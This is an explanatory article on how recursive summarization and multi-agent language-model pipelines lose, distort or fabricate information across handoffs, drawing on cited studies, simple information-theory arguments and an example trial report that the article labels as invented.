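# Information loss in recursive summarization and multi-agent language-model pipelines

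## How summary trees and agent pipelines pass text along

Recursive summarization is used when a text is too long for a language model (a program that writes text by predicting what comes next) to read at once. Software splits the text into pieces, the model summarizes each piece, and then it summarizes the summaries, repeating until only one is left. Multi-agent systems similarly divide work among several agents, each a language model with a role, instructions and often tools such as web search. Some of these agents act on another agent's report without reading the material behind it. In both arrangements, the final text has been rewritten several times, and any rewrite can drop something from the source (the original text or record), alter it, or add to it.

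### Context windows and chunks

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words (four tokens cover about three English words). Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once, and the instructions, source text and answer in progress must all fit inside it. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used GPT-3 models to summarize whole novels. Their window was 2,048 tokens, a few pages of print, and the books used in training averaged over 100,000 words. In *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4's window was still only 8,000 tokens. Books had to be split into chunks to fit windows of these sizes.

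Windows have since grown a great deal. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) uses Llama 3.1 models that accept 128,000 tokens, and mentions a reported two million for Google's Gemini. Pipelines still cut text, partly because some material (a large court case, everything a long web search turns up) is too long for the window, and partly because a model uses its window less well as it fills. A developers' guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns that recall of the window's contents declines before the window is full.

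Splitting a source of N tokens into chunks of c tokens gives N/c chunks, rounded up. Chang and colleagues keep c below the window size to leave room for the instructions and the summary, and they end every chunk at the end of a sentence. This procedure splits the text without regard to its meaning, so a boundary can fall between a claim and the paragraph that retracts it.

### Summary trees and running summaries

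In hierarchical merging, the model first summarizes each chunk separately. Software then joins neighbouring summaries end to end until they reach a length limit, and the model writes one new summary of the joined text. This process repeats until only one summary remains. The result is a tree, with the chunks at the bottom and the final summary at the top. Wu and colleagues number its levels by height, with tasks at height 0 summarizing original text and all higher tasks summarizing summaries. The model call that writes the final summary of a whole novel therefore receives none of the novel's original text.

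Chunks from late in a book are hard to summarize without context, so Wu and colleagues give the model each new chunk along with as many earlier summaries from the same level as will fit. This supplies a summary of some of what came before, but nothing of what comes after. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The wider chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the local passage and summarized the request as a marriage proposal.

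Incremental updating keeps a single running summary and takes the chunks in order. The model summarizes chunk 1, revises that summary using chunk 2, and continues through the last chunk. An extra prompt shortens the summary whenever it exceeds its limit. The model reads source text at every step, and it reads chunk 12 alongside a summary of chunks 1 to 11, which gives it more context than a bottom-level task in a plain tree has. But it reads each chunk only once, so when it reaches chunk 12, it has only what the running summary still contains of chunk 1.

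### How many rewritings

The number of levels in a tree follows from the length of the source. If each merge takes m summaries, then

levels ≈ 1 + ⌈log_m(N/c)⌉

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. The 1 stands for the row that reads the source. The logarithm counts how many times one has to divide the number of chunks by m before a single summary remains.

The American court cases in one of Ou and Lapata's test sets average 156,447 tokens, which fill 19.6 chunks of 8,000 tokens and so need 20. Assume that each merge takes eight summaries. Ou and Lapata cap a merge at 8,000 tokens and do not fix a count, but eight would fit if the summaries ran to about 1,000 tokens each. The 20 chunk summaries then fall into groups of eight, eight and four, which are merged into 3 summaries and then into 1. The formula also gives three levels, since log₈(19.6) is about 1.43, which rounds up to 2, and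 adding 1 makes 3. Any m from 5 to 19 gives the same result.

The model writes 24 summaries, 20 of them directly from court documents. At 1,000 tokens per summary, the text shrinks from about 156,000 tokens to 20,000, then 3,000, then 1,000. The final summary is less than one per cent of the original length, and information theory limits how much a message that short can preserve, however well it is written.

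In the tree, every detail is summarized three times, wherever it appears in the source, and a source eight times as long would need only one more level. Incremental updating adds a revision for each new chunk. With 20 chunks, a detail from chunk 1 has to survive its first summary and then 19 revisions, while a detail from chunk 20 has to survive only one revision.

### Agents in a line and agents under a coordinator

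A handoff is the text one agent uses to pass its work or findings to another. In the simplest arrangement, the agents form a line and each agent's output is the next agent's input. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this sequential interaction in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems. In software development, for example, one agent might write the requirements, another the design and a third the code. If the coding agent receives only the design, any customer request that the requirements left out is lost to every later stage. A relay is the strictest case, a chain in which each model sees only the previous model's message.

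*Chain of Agents* (2024) uses a line of agents to process long documents. Each worker agent reads one chunk and the message from the previous worker, then writes a message for the next. A manager agent answers the user's question from the last message. The method resembles incremental updating, except that the workers have a question from the start. *Chow-Liu Ordering for Long-Context Reasoning in Chain-of-Agents* (2026) prints prompts for such a chain. The worker's prompt asks for a summary that includes the evidence for answering the question. The manager's prompt explains that the source was too long and includes the instruction "You need to answer based on the summary", so the manager sees none of the source. *Chain of Agents* describes the last worker as able to read the full input, but this is true only in a loose sense, because that worker sees its own chunk word for word and everything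 earlier through one message. The early workers also choose what to keep with one question in mind, so they may have left out what someone would need to answer a different question from the same chain's output.

The other common design uses an orchestrator, an agent that assigns tasks to workers and combines their results. In *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025), each worker processes one segment of a long text and, by design, ignores its links to other segments. A manager then combines the workers' outputs. A link between page 10 and page 400 can reach the answer only if two workers each happen to report their half of it.

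Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a version for web research. A lead agent plans the work and starts several subagents, each of which searches in its own context window and sends back condensed findings. The lead agent writes its report from those findings. Once the report is written, a separate agent goes back to the source documents to find where citations belong. Text also passes down from the lead agent to the subagents, which depend on its task descriptions to know what the user wanted. Anthropic's engineers compare the risk of losing information in handoffs to the game of telephone, in which a whispered sentence changes as it passes from person to person.

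A single agent can also end up with only a summary of its own earlier work. When its working history nears the context window limit, software may replace that history with a short summary so that the agent can continue. This process is called compaction.

### Faithfulness and kinds of error

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, define faithfulness as staying consistent and truthful to the provided source, and distinguish it from factuality, which is being true of the world. A faithful summary of a mistaken report repeats the mistake, and an unfaithful summary can be correct. In an example from Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a news article about a London mayoral election never mentions the year, but a model's summary correctly adds 2016. They would accept such additions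 when they are true and improve the summary, while Ji and colleagues report very little tolerance for them in summarization. The stricter view seems better suited to a chain of summaries, because the next stage has no source to check whether an addition is true.

A summary can fail through omission, distortion, or fabrication. Omission is leaving out source content that matters for the summary's purpose. Every summary leaves things out, so whether a gap counts as an omission depends on that purpose. For example, nurses need a dosage table that investors can do without. Distortion is altering source content, such as by changing a number or relation, widening the scope, or making a stronger claim than the source makes. Fabrication is presenting content as coming from the source when nothing in the source supports it.

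Older work on summarization uses a different pair of terms, intrinsic and extrinsic error. Ji and colleagues define an intrinsic error as one that contradicts the source, as when the source dates the approval of an Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary dates it to 2021. An extrinsic error can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the source. Distortion corresponds only roughly to intrinsic error, and fabrication to extrinsic error. Maynez and colleagues, for example, classify errors by where the material came from. They count "former London mayor Sadiq Khan" as intrinsic because it misuses names and terms from the article, although they note only that the article does not confirm it. Neither term covers omission, because both describe what is in the output.

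The meaning of "extrinsic" has also shifted. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) keeps the older sense, but the benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) uses the word for output that conflicts with the model's training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures. Two papers' rates of extrinsic hallucination may therefore count different things.

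Whether a summary is judged faithful also depends on which text it is checked against. Higher up a tree, the model's direct input is itself a summary. Wu and colleagues built their tree to help people supervise a model's work on books they had not read. They asked these people to judge each intermediate summary against the model's direct input, not against the part of the book it covered. A merged summary can therefore match its input perfectly and still be wrong about the book.

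### An invented trial report, three levels up

The following report and its summaries are invented. In this example, the report takes up part of one chunk in a long file on a new drug.

> For 12 weeks, 240 adults with chronic migraine took either the drug or a placebo. Monthly headache days fell by 3.1 with the drug and by 2.4 with the placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among the 61 patients for whom two earlier drugs had failed, they fell by 4.0 with the drug and by 1.9 with the placebo. We had not planned this comparison. Nine patients on the drug and two on the placebo stopped because of dizziness. The drug may help patients who have not responded to other treatments.

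At the first level the model writes:

> In a 12-week trial in 240 adults with chronic migraine, monthly headache days fell by 3.1 with the drug and 2.4 with a placebo, not a significant difference. Among 61 patients for whom two earlier drugs had failed, they fell by 4.0 with the drug and 1.9 with the placebo. The drug may help such patients. Some participants stopped because of dizziness.

The report supports every sentence of this. What has gone is the remark that nobody planned the comparison among the 61, and that is an omission that matters, because researchers who look through enough subgroups afterwards will tend to find one in which the drug looks good by chance. The nine-to-two split on dizziness has gone as well. The second level merges this summary with others from the file:

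> In a trial of 240 adults with chronic migraine, the drug cut headache days by 4.0 a month, against 1.9 for a placebo. It helps patients who have not responded to other treatments.

Now there is distortion, twice over. The result for 61 patients has become the result for all 240, and "may help" has hardened into "helps". The disappointing main result and the dizziness are both missing. Then the third level:

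> A placebo-controlled trial in 240 adults showed that the drug relieves chronic migraine, with 4.0 fewer headache days a month. The benefit lasted for six months after treatment ended.

The last sentence is a fabrication because the report has no information about what happened after week 12. It might still be true, since another trial could have found it. In the older terms, it is an extrinsic error, and the figure of 4.0 for the whole trial is an intrinsic one.

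Checking the third level against the second will catch the six months but miss the 4.0, which appears in both. Checking against the first level will catch the 4.0. To find the missing remark about the unplanned comparison, a checker has to start from the report and look for the remark in each summary, because checking a summary's statements one by one will not reveal what it left out.

The final reader usually has only the third-level summary. It gives a sample size, a placebo and a figure, and nothing in the prose shows that the main result is missing, because the model writes complete sentences at every level, whatever its input. Keeping the intermediate summaries helps somewhat. Wu and colleagues note that a person with access to the tree can trace an isolated fact back to the original text. Tracing would settle the question about the 4.0 and show that the six months had no source in the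 original. It would not recover the dizziness, because the final summary contains no mention of it to trace.

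## What an accurate short message can still lose

A reader who has only a summary cannot recover what it leaves out, even if every sentence in it is true. The data processing inequality is the general form of this claim in information theory. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies it to agents that pass text to one another.

### The data processing inequality

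Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a question has four equally likely answers. Someone who reads the full source learns which one is right, gaining 2 bits, the equivalent of two yes-or-no answers. Someone who reads only a message that rules out two of the four gains 1 bit and has to guess between the remaining two, so they are right half the time.

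Tran and Kiela write Y for the correct answer, C for the full context that a single agent would have, and M for the messages that pass between agents in a pipeline. If the agents compute M from C, then

I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)

where I(Y;C) is the mutual information between the answer and the context. The messages can hold at most as much information about the answer as the context does. This remains true if writing them involves chance, as it does when a language model samples its words.

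The lowest error rate a reader can reach from C is never higher than the lowest from M. A reader who has C can write M from it, as the agents did, and then use the best possible way of answering from M. This matches the lowest error rate from M, and using C directly may lower it further.

A short message can carry all the information the next agent needs. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines the loss at a handoff as the information about the next agent's task that the sender had but the handoff lacks. In one of the paper's tests, a text game about household chores called ALFWorld, one agent finds an object and another does the chore with it, so a handoff that gives the object's location loses nothing the second agent needs. In WorkBench, a set of office tasks involving email and calendars, the second agent needs exact record numbers and timestamps that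 the first agent looked up, and a short handoff can easily leave one out.

A handoff can also give the next agent everything it needs but leave out something a later agent needs. In a software pipeline, for example, the design agent may not need the customer's preferred date format, but the coding agent two steps later does.

### What the comparison assumes

The inequality is a theorem, but using it to argue for a single agent requires further conditions. Tran and Kiela state that the single agent and the pipeline must get the same budget of thinking tokens (the text a model writes for itself before answering), and that the single agent must make perfect use of its context. The single agent must also have everything that the pipeline's agents read. In Anthropic's research system, C would be every page that any subagent opened, and these pages may not fit in one context window.

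A summary can help a reader even when it contains nothing that was not already in the source, because real readers cannot always make perfect use of the source. For example, a hundred transactions determine a ledger's balance exactly, so a note giving the balance adds no information in the sense of the data processing inequality. The note still helps someone who cannot reliably add up a hundred numbers. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* criticizes the standard measure of information for assuming observers with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already proposed a measure that depends on what a given reader can compute. Under their measure, computation can create information, contrary to the inequality.

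*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves that when all agents hold the same evidence, exchanging messages cannot add information about the answer. The paper notes that this result applies to ideal readers. A real model may still improve through discussion, because discussion is one way to apply more computation to the same evidence.

Tran and Kiela tested their prediction on two sets of multi-step reasoning questions, using four models and five multi-agent designs. With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8 per cent correct and a sequential pipeline averaged 37.9 per cent. At 10,000 tokens, the single agent reached 42.6 per cent, and the three multi-agent designs that give every worker the whole question came within a point of it. The two designs in which a planner first splits the question stayed lower, at 38.7 and 39.9 per cent, as one would expect if splitting and handoffs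 lose information. With only 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, several multi-agent designs scored higher than the single agent.

They then damaged the context in a test on one model. With 30 per cent of the tokens replaced by random ones, the single agent did better than the pipeline, but with 70 per cent replaced, the pipeline did clearly better. Both started from the same damaged text, so the pipeline's advantage must have come from how the model handled the text, not from having more information. When the damage consisted of irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, which is closer to an ordinary long source, the single agent did better throughout.

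### When a fresh start is worth the loss

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, reply with a model in which the single agent gets worse as its context fills. Each step of a task adds text to the context, and the attention tax is the extra chance of failure from working with a longer context. A fresh agent that starts from a short note avoids this tax but incurs a handoff tax for whatever the note leaves out. If the chance of failure does not depend on length, a fresh start gains nothing, and the single agent never does worse than a chain of agents. This is the case that Tran and Kiela's argument covers.

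Suppose instead that failure rises steadily with length, and that a fresh agent takes over at every step. The chain then does better once the number of steps L satisfies

L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

where h is the cost of one handoff, s is the length of the note in tokens, k is the number of tokens each step adds, and λ is the rise in failure per token. Anchan and Sen measure failure as −log(1 − p), which is close to the probability p when p is small. In their illustration, each step adds 400 tokens, the note has 300, a handoff costs 0.02, and λ is 0.000005. The right-hand side comes to 21.5, so the chain wins from 22 steps on.

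They also ran a real test, in which the model gpt-oss-20b kept the running balance of a ledger. The single agent got 2.7 per cent of steps wrong when its context was under 2,000 tokens and 71 per cent when it was over 36,000. From these rates and a separate measurement of the handoff cost, they predicted that a chain that switched to a new agent every five transactions would start to outperform the single agent at 10 transactions. They ran the chain at 20, 50 and 100 transactions.

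| Transactions | Single agent, final balance right | Chain of agents, final balance right |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

This is good evidence that a real model can gain from a short note, though the conditions favoured the note. Its writer had to include the balance, every amount still on hold, and the last twelve transactions. Later entries could refer back only to open holds or to transactions up to twelve steps earlier, so the designers knew in advance what the next agents would need. Someone summarizing a court file or a long web search does not know what later readers will need. The matched budgets also excluded the tokens used to write notes, and at 20 transactions the chain generated twice as many tokens as the single agent. Nobody tested the systems on fewer than 10 transactions, where the single agent should have won.

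On several kinds of task, Yu and colleagues gave a model the same sequence of subtasks twice, once with the full history in view and once with short handoffs between separate workers. In ALFWorld, the handoffs raised the success rate by 19.4 percentage points for their weakest model, Qwen2.5-7B, and by 2.3 points for their strongest, Qwen3.5-27B. In a travel-planning test with limits that apply to the whole trip, such as a total budget, handoffs raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 16.1 points but lowered the strongest model's by 23.3.

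Their explanation is that a strong model handles a cluttered history well, so it gains little from a shorter one and is hurt more by the missing details. That seems plausible, but three models are not many to test it on. Their theory also depends on a value for model capability that they did not measure, and they judged how hard it would be to write a sufficient handoff from the structure of each task. The theory therefore suggests when a shorter history is more likely to help or hurt, but it doesn't give the point at which one changes to the other.

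### Two honest reports of 50 per cent

In many pipelines, no agent ever has all the evidence. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, set three requirements for a team of agents in this position. The form of the message must be able to hold what the joint answer needs (sufficiency), the sender must pick out the relevant evidence and send it (selection), and the receiver must use it correctly (utilization).

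Their simplest example shows how accurate reports can be insufficient. One agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. The types are independent and equally likely. Each agent reports the probability that the order and delivery match. Whichever type an agent sees, the other is the same half the time, so both truthfully report 50 per cent. Someone who receives both reports is no closer to knowing whether the types match, but would know if the agents had sent the types themselves.

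Chu and Shen measure the loss with logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. The loss is zero for a forecaster who has the two types, but with the two reports the best forecast is 50 per cent, which gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.693 nats (nats are the unit for natural logarithms, and log 2 nats is 1 bit). The reports have therefore lost all the information there was about the yes-or-no answer, even though neither agent lied, miscalculated or forgot anything.

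Probabilities are sometimes enough. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be faulty or sound, and three agents each read a sensor that is right 70 per cent of the time, with independent errors. Two report a 70 per cent chance of a fault and one reports 30 per cent. Multiplying the odds (7 to 3, 7 to 3 and 3 to 7) gives 7 to 3, or 70 per cent, exactly what someone who saw all three readings would conclude. This works because each reading bears on the answer by itself, whereas each connector type matters only in combination with the other. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a three-bit example equivalent to asking whether three coin flips gave an odd number of heads. Knowing any two flips leaves the chance at 50 per cent, so a handoff that drops one flip loses all information about the answer.

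Chu and Shen tested a version of the connector task that added requirements for capacity and temperature. The result was correct in 44 of 60 cases when agents sent probabilities and a formula combined them, and in all 60 when a fixed rule forwarded the specifications to a model. Answering "incompatible" every time would score about as well as the probabilities did, because only 18 of the 64 possible pairs of order and product are compatible.

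Both Qwen3.5 models in the test reported exactly the right probabilities, so the errors came from the format. In a further task with nine settings, the larger model's penalty for using probabilities was within 0.020 nats of the theoretical loss. The smaller model's penalty was further from the theoretical loss because the model also made its own mistakes. The loss can be calculated this way only because the tasks are synthetic and the experimenters know every probability, which nobody does for ordinary documents. But with ordinary documents too, an agent that passes on only its verdict may leave out a fact that matters when combined with another agent's fact.

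### Writing before the question arrives

In the lookup task, one agent holds a table of K yes-or-no entries showing which error codes call for a repair. Another agent knows which code came up. To answer, they must select the table's entry for that code.

If the table holder has to write first, it doesn't know which entry the other agent will need. There are 2^K possible tables, and a message that can answer any question about the table without error has to distinguish all of them, which takes K bits. Even if a small rate of errors is allowed, the message still needs on the order of K bits. If the other agent asks first, it can name one of K codes in log₂ K bits, rounded up, and the reply takes one bit. For a table of 1,024 entries, asking first takes 11 bits in total, compared with roughly a thousand if the table holder writes first. A model that summarizes a document before anyone has asked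 about it is in the same position as a table holder that writes first.

Chu and Shen used tables of 16 and 64 entries and allowed 64 tokens across all messages. When the table holder didn't know the question, it followed a fixed rule and sent the first seven entries. These included the right entry in 29 of 100 cases, and the reader got 74 right, some of them by luck. When the agent with the code asked first, both Qwen models got all 100 right. Both methods also scored 100 when the table holder could see the code from the start, which confirms that the errors came from not knowing the question.

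The advantage of asking first depends on how compactly the agents write. They wrote each entry in the form "E017=1", which uses several tokens to convey one bit, so a full table of 64 entries took 460 tokens. In hexadecimal, which packs four entries into one character, the same table and the question together took at most 33 tokens. At these sizes, a single message worked as well as asking first, and both methods were correct in all 50 sampled cases.

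Compact messages can be hard to read, though, which can reduce utilization. A table of 1,024 entries in hexadecimal fitted into 256 tokens, so the message contained everything needed, but the larger Qwen model answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. With eight times the reasoning allowance, it answered all 25 correctly. Three errors in 25 are too few to estimate reliably how often this happens, but they do show that a complete message doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

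Asking first can also fail. With Gemma, a small model from Google, the agent that had the code often sent an empty message, and the question did not arrive in 32 of 50 cases. Asking first gave 35 correct answers, compared with 37 for sending part of the table. In the 16 cases where both the question and the right entry reached the reader, the reader always answered correctly. Asking first also takes more model calls, and with the larger Qwen model it processed about 12,200 tokens per case, compared with 4,700 for the single message.

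### Small losses over many steps

A simple model shows how losses build up when one message follows another. Let r be the share of facts that survives one rewriting. If every rewriting keeps the same share of what reaches it, the share left after d rewritings is r^d. With r = 0.95 and six steps,

0.95^6 ≈ 0.74

so about a quarter of the facts are gone, although each step kept nineteen out of twenty. To have 90 per cent left after six steps, each step would need to keep 98.3 per cent.

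In the 20-chunk court case, a detail has about a 0.86 chance (0.95^3) of surviving the tree's three summaries. Under incremental updating, a detail from the first chunk has only about a 0.36 chance (0.95^20). A conclusion that rests on several facts is less likely to survive than a single fact. If it needs three facts, and each has a 0.74 chance of surviving six steps, all three survive only about 40 per cent of the time.

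Losses compound in the same way in Anchan and Sen's model. When a fresh agent takes over at every step, the chance of finishing L steps correctly is at most e^(−(L−1)h), where h measures the loss at each handoff. A 5 per cent loss corresponds to h ≈ 0.051. For a reasonable chance of finishing a million-step task, h would have to be around one in a million, which in practice means passing on the complete state of the task instead of a summary. They cite a system that solved a million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle by passing on the position of every disk at each step.

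The formula r^d assumes that every step loses the same share. The summary tree gives little reason to expect this, since its first level shortens the text about eightfold and its last only threefold. Measured relays can also lose facts unevenly. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), a strong model still had at least 97.3 per cent of the facts after six hops, and most of the loss occurred in the first writing.

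The formula r^d also assumes that losses are independent, so that a fact that has survived five rewritings is no safer in the sixth than any other fact. Models probably favour the same sort of content each time. If so, the facts most at risk disappear early and the rest last longer than r^d predicts. Anchan and Sen saw something similar in their ledgers, where errors clustered in the hard ones. Their formula predicted that the single agent would complete 50 transactions without an error in the scored steps 1 per cent of the time, but it did so 6 per cent of the time.

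The formula also assumes that no step goes back to the source. This matters because *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) traces most of the loss in its chains to agents writing each note from the previous one. And r^d counts only whether a fact survives, not whether it was distorted, so it would count the 4.0 headache days in the invented trial as kept.

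## Summarizing a book in pieces and merging them

A pipeline that summarizes a book makes several kinds of model call, which take different inputs and produce different kinds of error. A formula such as r^d ignores these differences because it uses the same r for every step. Studies of novels and court files have compared the kinds of call in some detail.

### What each call can read

Chang and colleagues tested a version of hierarchical merging with three prompts, one for summarizing chunks and two for merging summaries. The second merge prompt adds merged summaries from earlier in the book, so that the new summary can follow on from them. Incremental updating also uses three prompts, for summarizing the first chunk, revising the summary and shortening it.

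Prompts for this method can be very plain. Ou and Lapata ask for a summary "containing all key information" at the first level and use the same phrase when merging summaries. Their merge prompt includes no instructions for handling disagreements between two summaries.

| Call | What the model reads | Errors that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize a chunk | The chunk, sometimes with earlier summaries | A detail disappears because its importance only shows later; an ambiguous passage gets the wrong reading |
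| Merge summaries | Several summaries, sometimes with an earlier merged one | Actions move to the wrong character; one person with two names becomes two people |
| Update the running summary | The running summary and the next chunk | New material pushes out old; a new event gets attached to something already garbled |
| Shorten the running summary | The running summary | Details disappear or change with no source text in view |

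Updating a running summary has an advantage over merging summaries, because the model can use new source text to correct earlier errors. If the running summary gives a character the wrong job and the next chunk mentions the right one, the model can fix it. In a plain merge, the model can notice an error only if two summaries contradict each other or one contains something implausible, and it has no source text to check.

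### Judging a summary without reading the book

Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used book summarization as a test case for scalable oversight, the problem of training a model on tasks that take too long for people to check. One of their paid labelers needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it. A single task in the tree took less than a fiftieth of that time because the labeler had only a few pages to read.

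The chunks were about 600 tokens long, and the model summarized each in at most 128 tokens. It merged these summaries 10 to 13 at a time, then merged the results up to eight at a time. An average book produced about 200 chunks and 20 first-level merges, usually with two more levels of merging above them. A detail therefore usually had to survive four rounds of summarizing to appear in the final summary, which could be no longer than 384 tokens, or roughly 290 words.

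GPT-3 first learned to imitate summaries written by labelers. Labelers then compared pairs of the model's own summaries, and a second model learned to predict which one they would prefer. Reinforcement learning then trained the summarizer to write summaries that the second model scored highly. The same summarizer handled every level of the tree.

Each summary was rewarded separately, and the reward for a merged summary was not passed back to the chunk summaries beneath it. A summary of chapter 2 could therefore score well even if it left out a clue that matters only in chapter 30. Wu and colleagues say this is likely to be a problem for mystery novels. They also describe a love or resentment that builds through many small signs, which together form a main theme of the book but are each too minor for a chapter summary.

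The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which the model had seen in training. Two labelers read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries got a 6 and just over 15 per cent got a 5. The average rating for the model's summaries was well below that for the human ones.

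Ratings for whole books were also significantly lower than ratings for any of the separate tasks in the tree. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors at lower levels, which compound at each merge. Compounding very likely explains part of the drop, since labelers who rated a single merge could not see errors inherited from below. But ratings may also have dropped because covering a novel in 290 words is harder than covering a page in 100.

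In a second test, which isolates the last merge better, a question-answering model received either the final summary of a book or film script, or the summaries one level down, joined end to end. Its answers scored 18.5 for word overlap with the correct answers when it had the final summary, and 21.0 when it had the level below. The last merge had removed things the questions asked about, as expected when the text gets shorter.

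Putting the question into every prompt in the tree gave 29 correct answers in a sample of 100 questions, compared with 10 from the ordinary tree. Asking first had the same advantage in the lookup task. The drawback is also similar, because the model has to go through the whole book again for each new question.

Labelers complained most often that the model confused characters. The narrator of the novel *In an Instant*, Finn, dies in a car crash and watches over her family as a ghost. In one model summary, the crash kills her friend Mo instead, and Finn's brother Oz becomes the brother of another character. In a model summary of *Transcendent Kingdom*, a brother named Buzz dies of a heroin overdose in the first paragraph, and Nana dies of one in the second. The human summary has one brother, Nana, and one overdose. It looks as if the two names came from different parts of the book and no later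 call merged them into one person.

Some fabrications came from the model's training. When the team renamed Voldemort and other characters in a Harry Potter book, the model still wrote "Voldemort" where the text said "you-know-who." A summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games* included characters from the original trilogy who do not appear in the prequel.

### Errors visible in the summary alone

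By 2023, models could run both algorithms from prompts, without special training. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 use each method to summarize 100 books averaging 190,000 tokens. They chose books from the previous year because models have often memorized older books along with their study guides. Four annotators read the summaries, marked anything confusing, and wrote a question about it. They marked 840 passages in the incremental summaries and 353 in the merged ones. The team sorted these into eight types.

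| Type of error | What the annotator noticed | Incremental, per 100 sentences | Merged, per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | A person, object or place lacks explanation | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Event omission | An event lacks key details | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Causal omission | A reason or motive is missing | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Discontinuity | The time or point of view jumps | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Salience | A detail has no bearing on the plot | 1.4 | 1.0 |
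| Language | The grammar or wording is unclear | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Inconsistency | Two statements conflict | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Duplication | The same information appears twice | 2.1 | 1.2 |

The three kinds of omission make up about 65 per cent of the errors in the incremental summaries and 57 per cent of those in the merged ones. The merged summaries had a lower rate of every type of error except inconsistency. For inconsistency, the unrounded figures are 1.03 for merged summaries and 0.97 for incremental ones, a difference too small to mean much.

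The annotators had only the summary, so "omission" in this table covers only gaps they could notice without the book. They could see that a "mysterious man" had no name, but not that an entire subplot was absent. In the invented drug trial, they would have had no reason to ask about the missing dizziness.

For the same reason, checking a summary for coherence doesn't show whether it is faithful to the book. A smooth summary of events that never happen in the book would pass, and an accurate summary of a confusing novel might be marked as incoherent in many places.

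The same limit applies to the automatic score that the team developed from these annotations. GPT-4 looks for the eight error types in each sentence of a summary, without the book, and the score is

score = sentences with no error found / all sentences

expressed as a percentage. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, GPT-4 scored 89.1 for merging and 82.5 for updating. Claude 2, an Anthropic model of the time, scored 91.1 and 78.6. When Claude 2 read chunks of 88,000 tokens instead, its score for merging hardly changed (90.3), but its score for updating rose to 90.9. A book of average length has 93 of the small chunks and only three of the large ones, so the number of updates falls from 92 to two. Updating seems to have damaged coherence mainly through sheer repetition.

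Yet the large chunks had a drawback that the score could not measure. *A History of Burning* follows several generations of an Indian family in Uganda, and when Claude 2 summarized it in large chunks, it left out the first generation's entire story. Claude 2 also named the wrong woman as one character's mother. GPT-4 got that character's parentage right in one place and wrong in another. Only GPT-4's kind of error creates a contradiction that a reader of the summary could notice.

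When the annotators compared pairs of summaries, they preferred updating for its level of detail by 83 per cent to 11, though this doesn't show that the details were right. They preferred merging for its structure by 59 to 35, and leaned slightly towards it overall, by 54 to 44.

*CourtPressGER* (2025), a dataset of German court decisions and their press releases, cites the coherence result when explaining why it uses merging for decisions that exceed a model's context window. But readers of a press release need an accurate account of the ruling, and the coherence scores don't measure accuracy.

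### Whether merging makes summaries less faithful

Two papers from 2025 measured faithfulness more directly, and at first they seem to disagree. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o summarize sets of news articles and scientific texts in three ways: with a single prompt containing everything, by hierarchical merging, and by incremental updating. Both piecemeal methods produced less faithful summaries than the single prompt on all five datasets.

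Ou and Lapata compared merging with a single pass on 151 American court cases and 194 recent novels, using Llama 3.1 models. On one of their measures, fact precision, merging won. Their other measures give a more complicated picture. These are the results for the larger model, which has 70 billion parameters:

| Measure | Cases, single pass | Cases, merging | Novels, single pass | Novels, merging |
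|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact precision | 46.7 | 57.5 | 55.8 | 59.4 |
| Fact recall | 37.3 | 41.5 | 25.8 | 32.7 |
| AlignScore | 77.6 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 57.8 |
| SummaC | 43.5 | 43.4 | 38.4 | 39.1 |

The first two rows compare the model's summary with an expert's. Fact precision is the share of the model's facts that the expert's summary supports, and fact recall here is the share of the expert's facts that appear in the model's summary. GPT-4o-mini makes both judgments. AlignScore and SummaC are automatic measures that compare the model's summary with the source.

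Merging barely improves scores on the two source-based measures. With the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model, merging had a lower AlignScore, at 72.9 against 79.3 on the cases and 55.8 against 60.7 on the novels. So part of the disagreement between the two papers also appears between the second paper's own measures. Fact precision counts a true statement as wrong if the expert left it out, so a method can score higher by choosing the same events as the expert, without making fewer false statements about the book.

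The baselines also differ. In the first comparison, the inputs averaged between about 800 and 7,600 words, so GPT-4o could read every one in full and they did not need to be split. Many of the court cases and novels, however, exceeded Llama's 128,000-token context window, so the single pass left out the end. This removes about a sixth of a court case of average length, but at most a few per cent of an average novel. The gap in precision was also much smaller on novels (3.6 points against 10.8), as one would expect if truncation explains part of the advantage.

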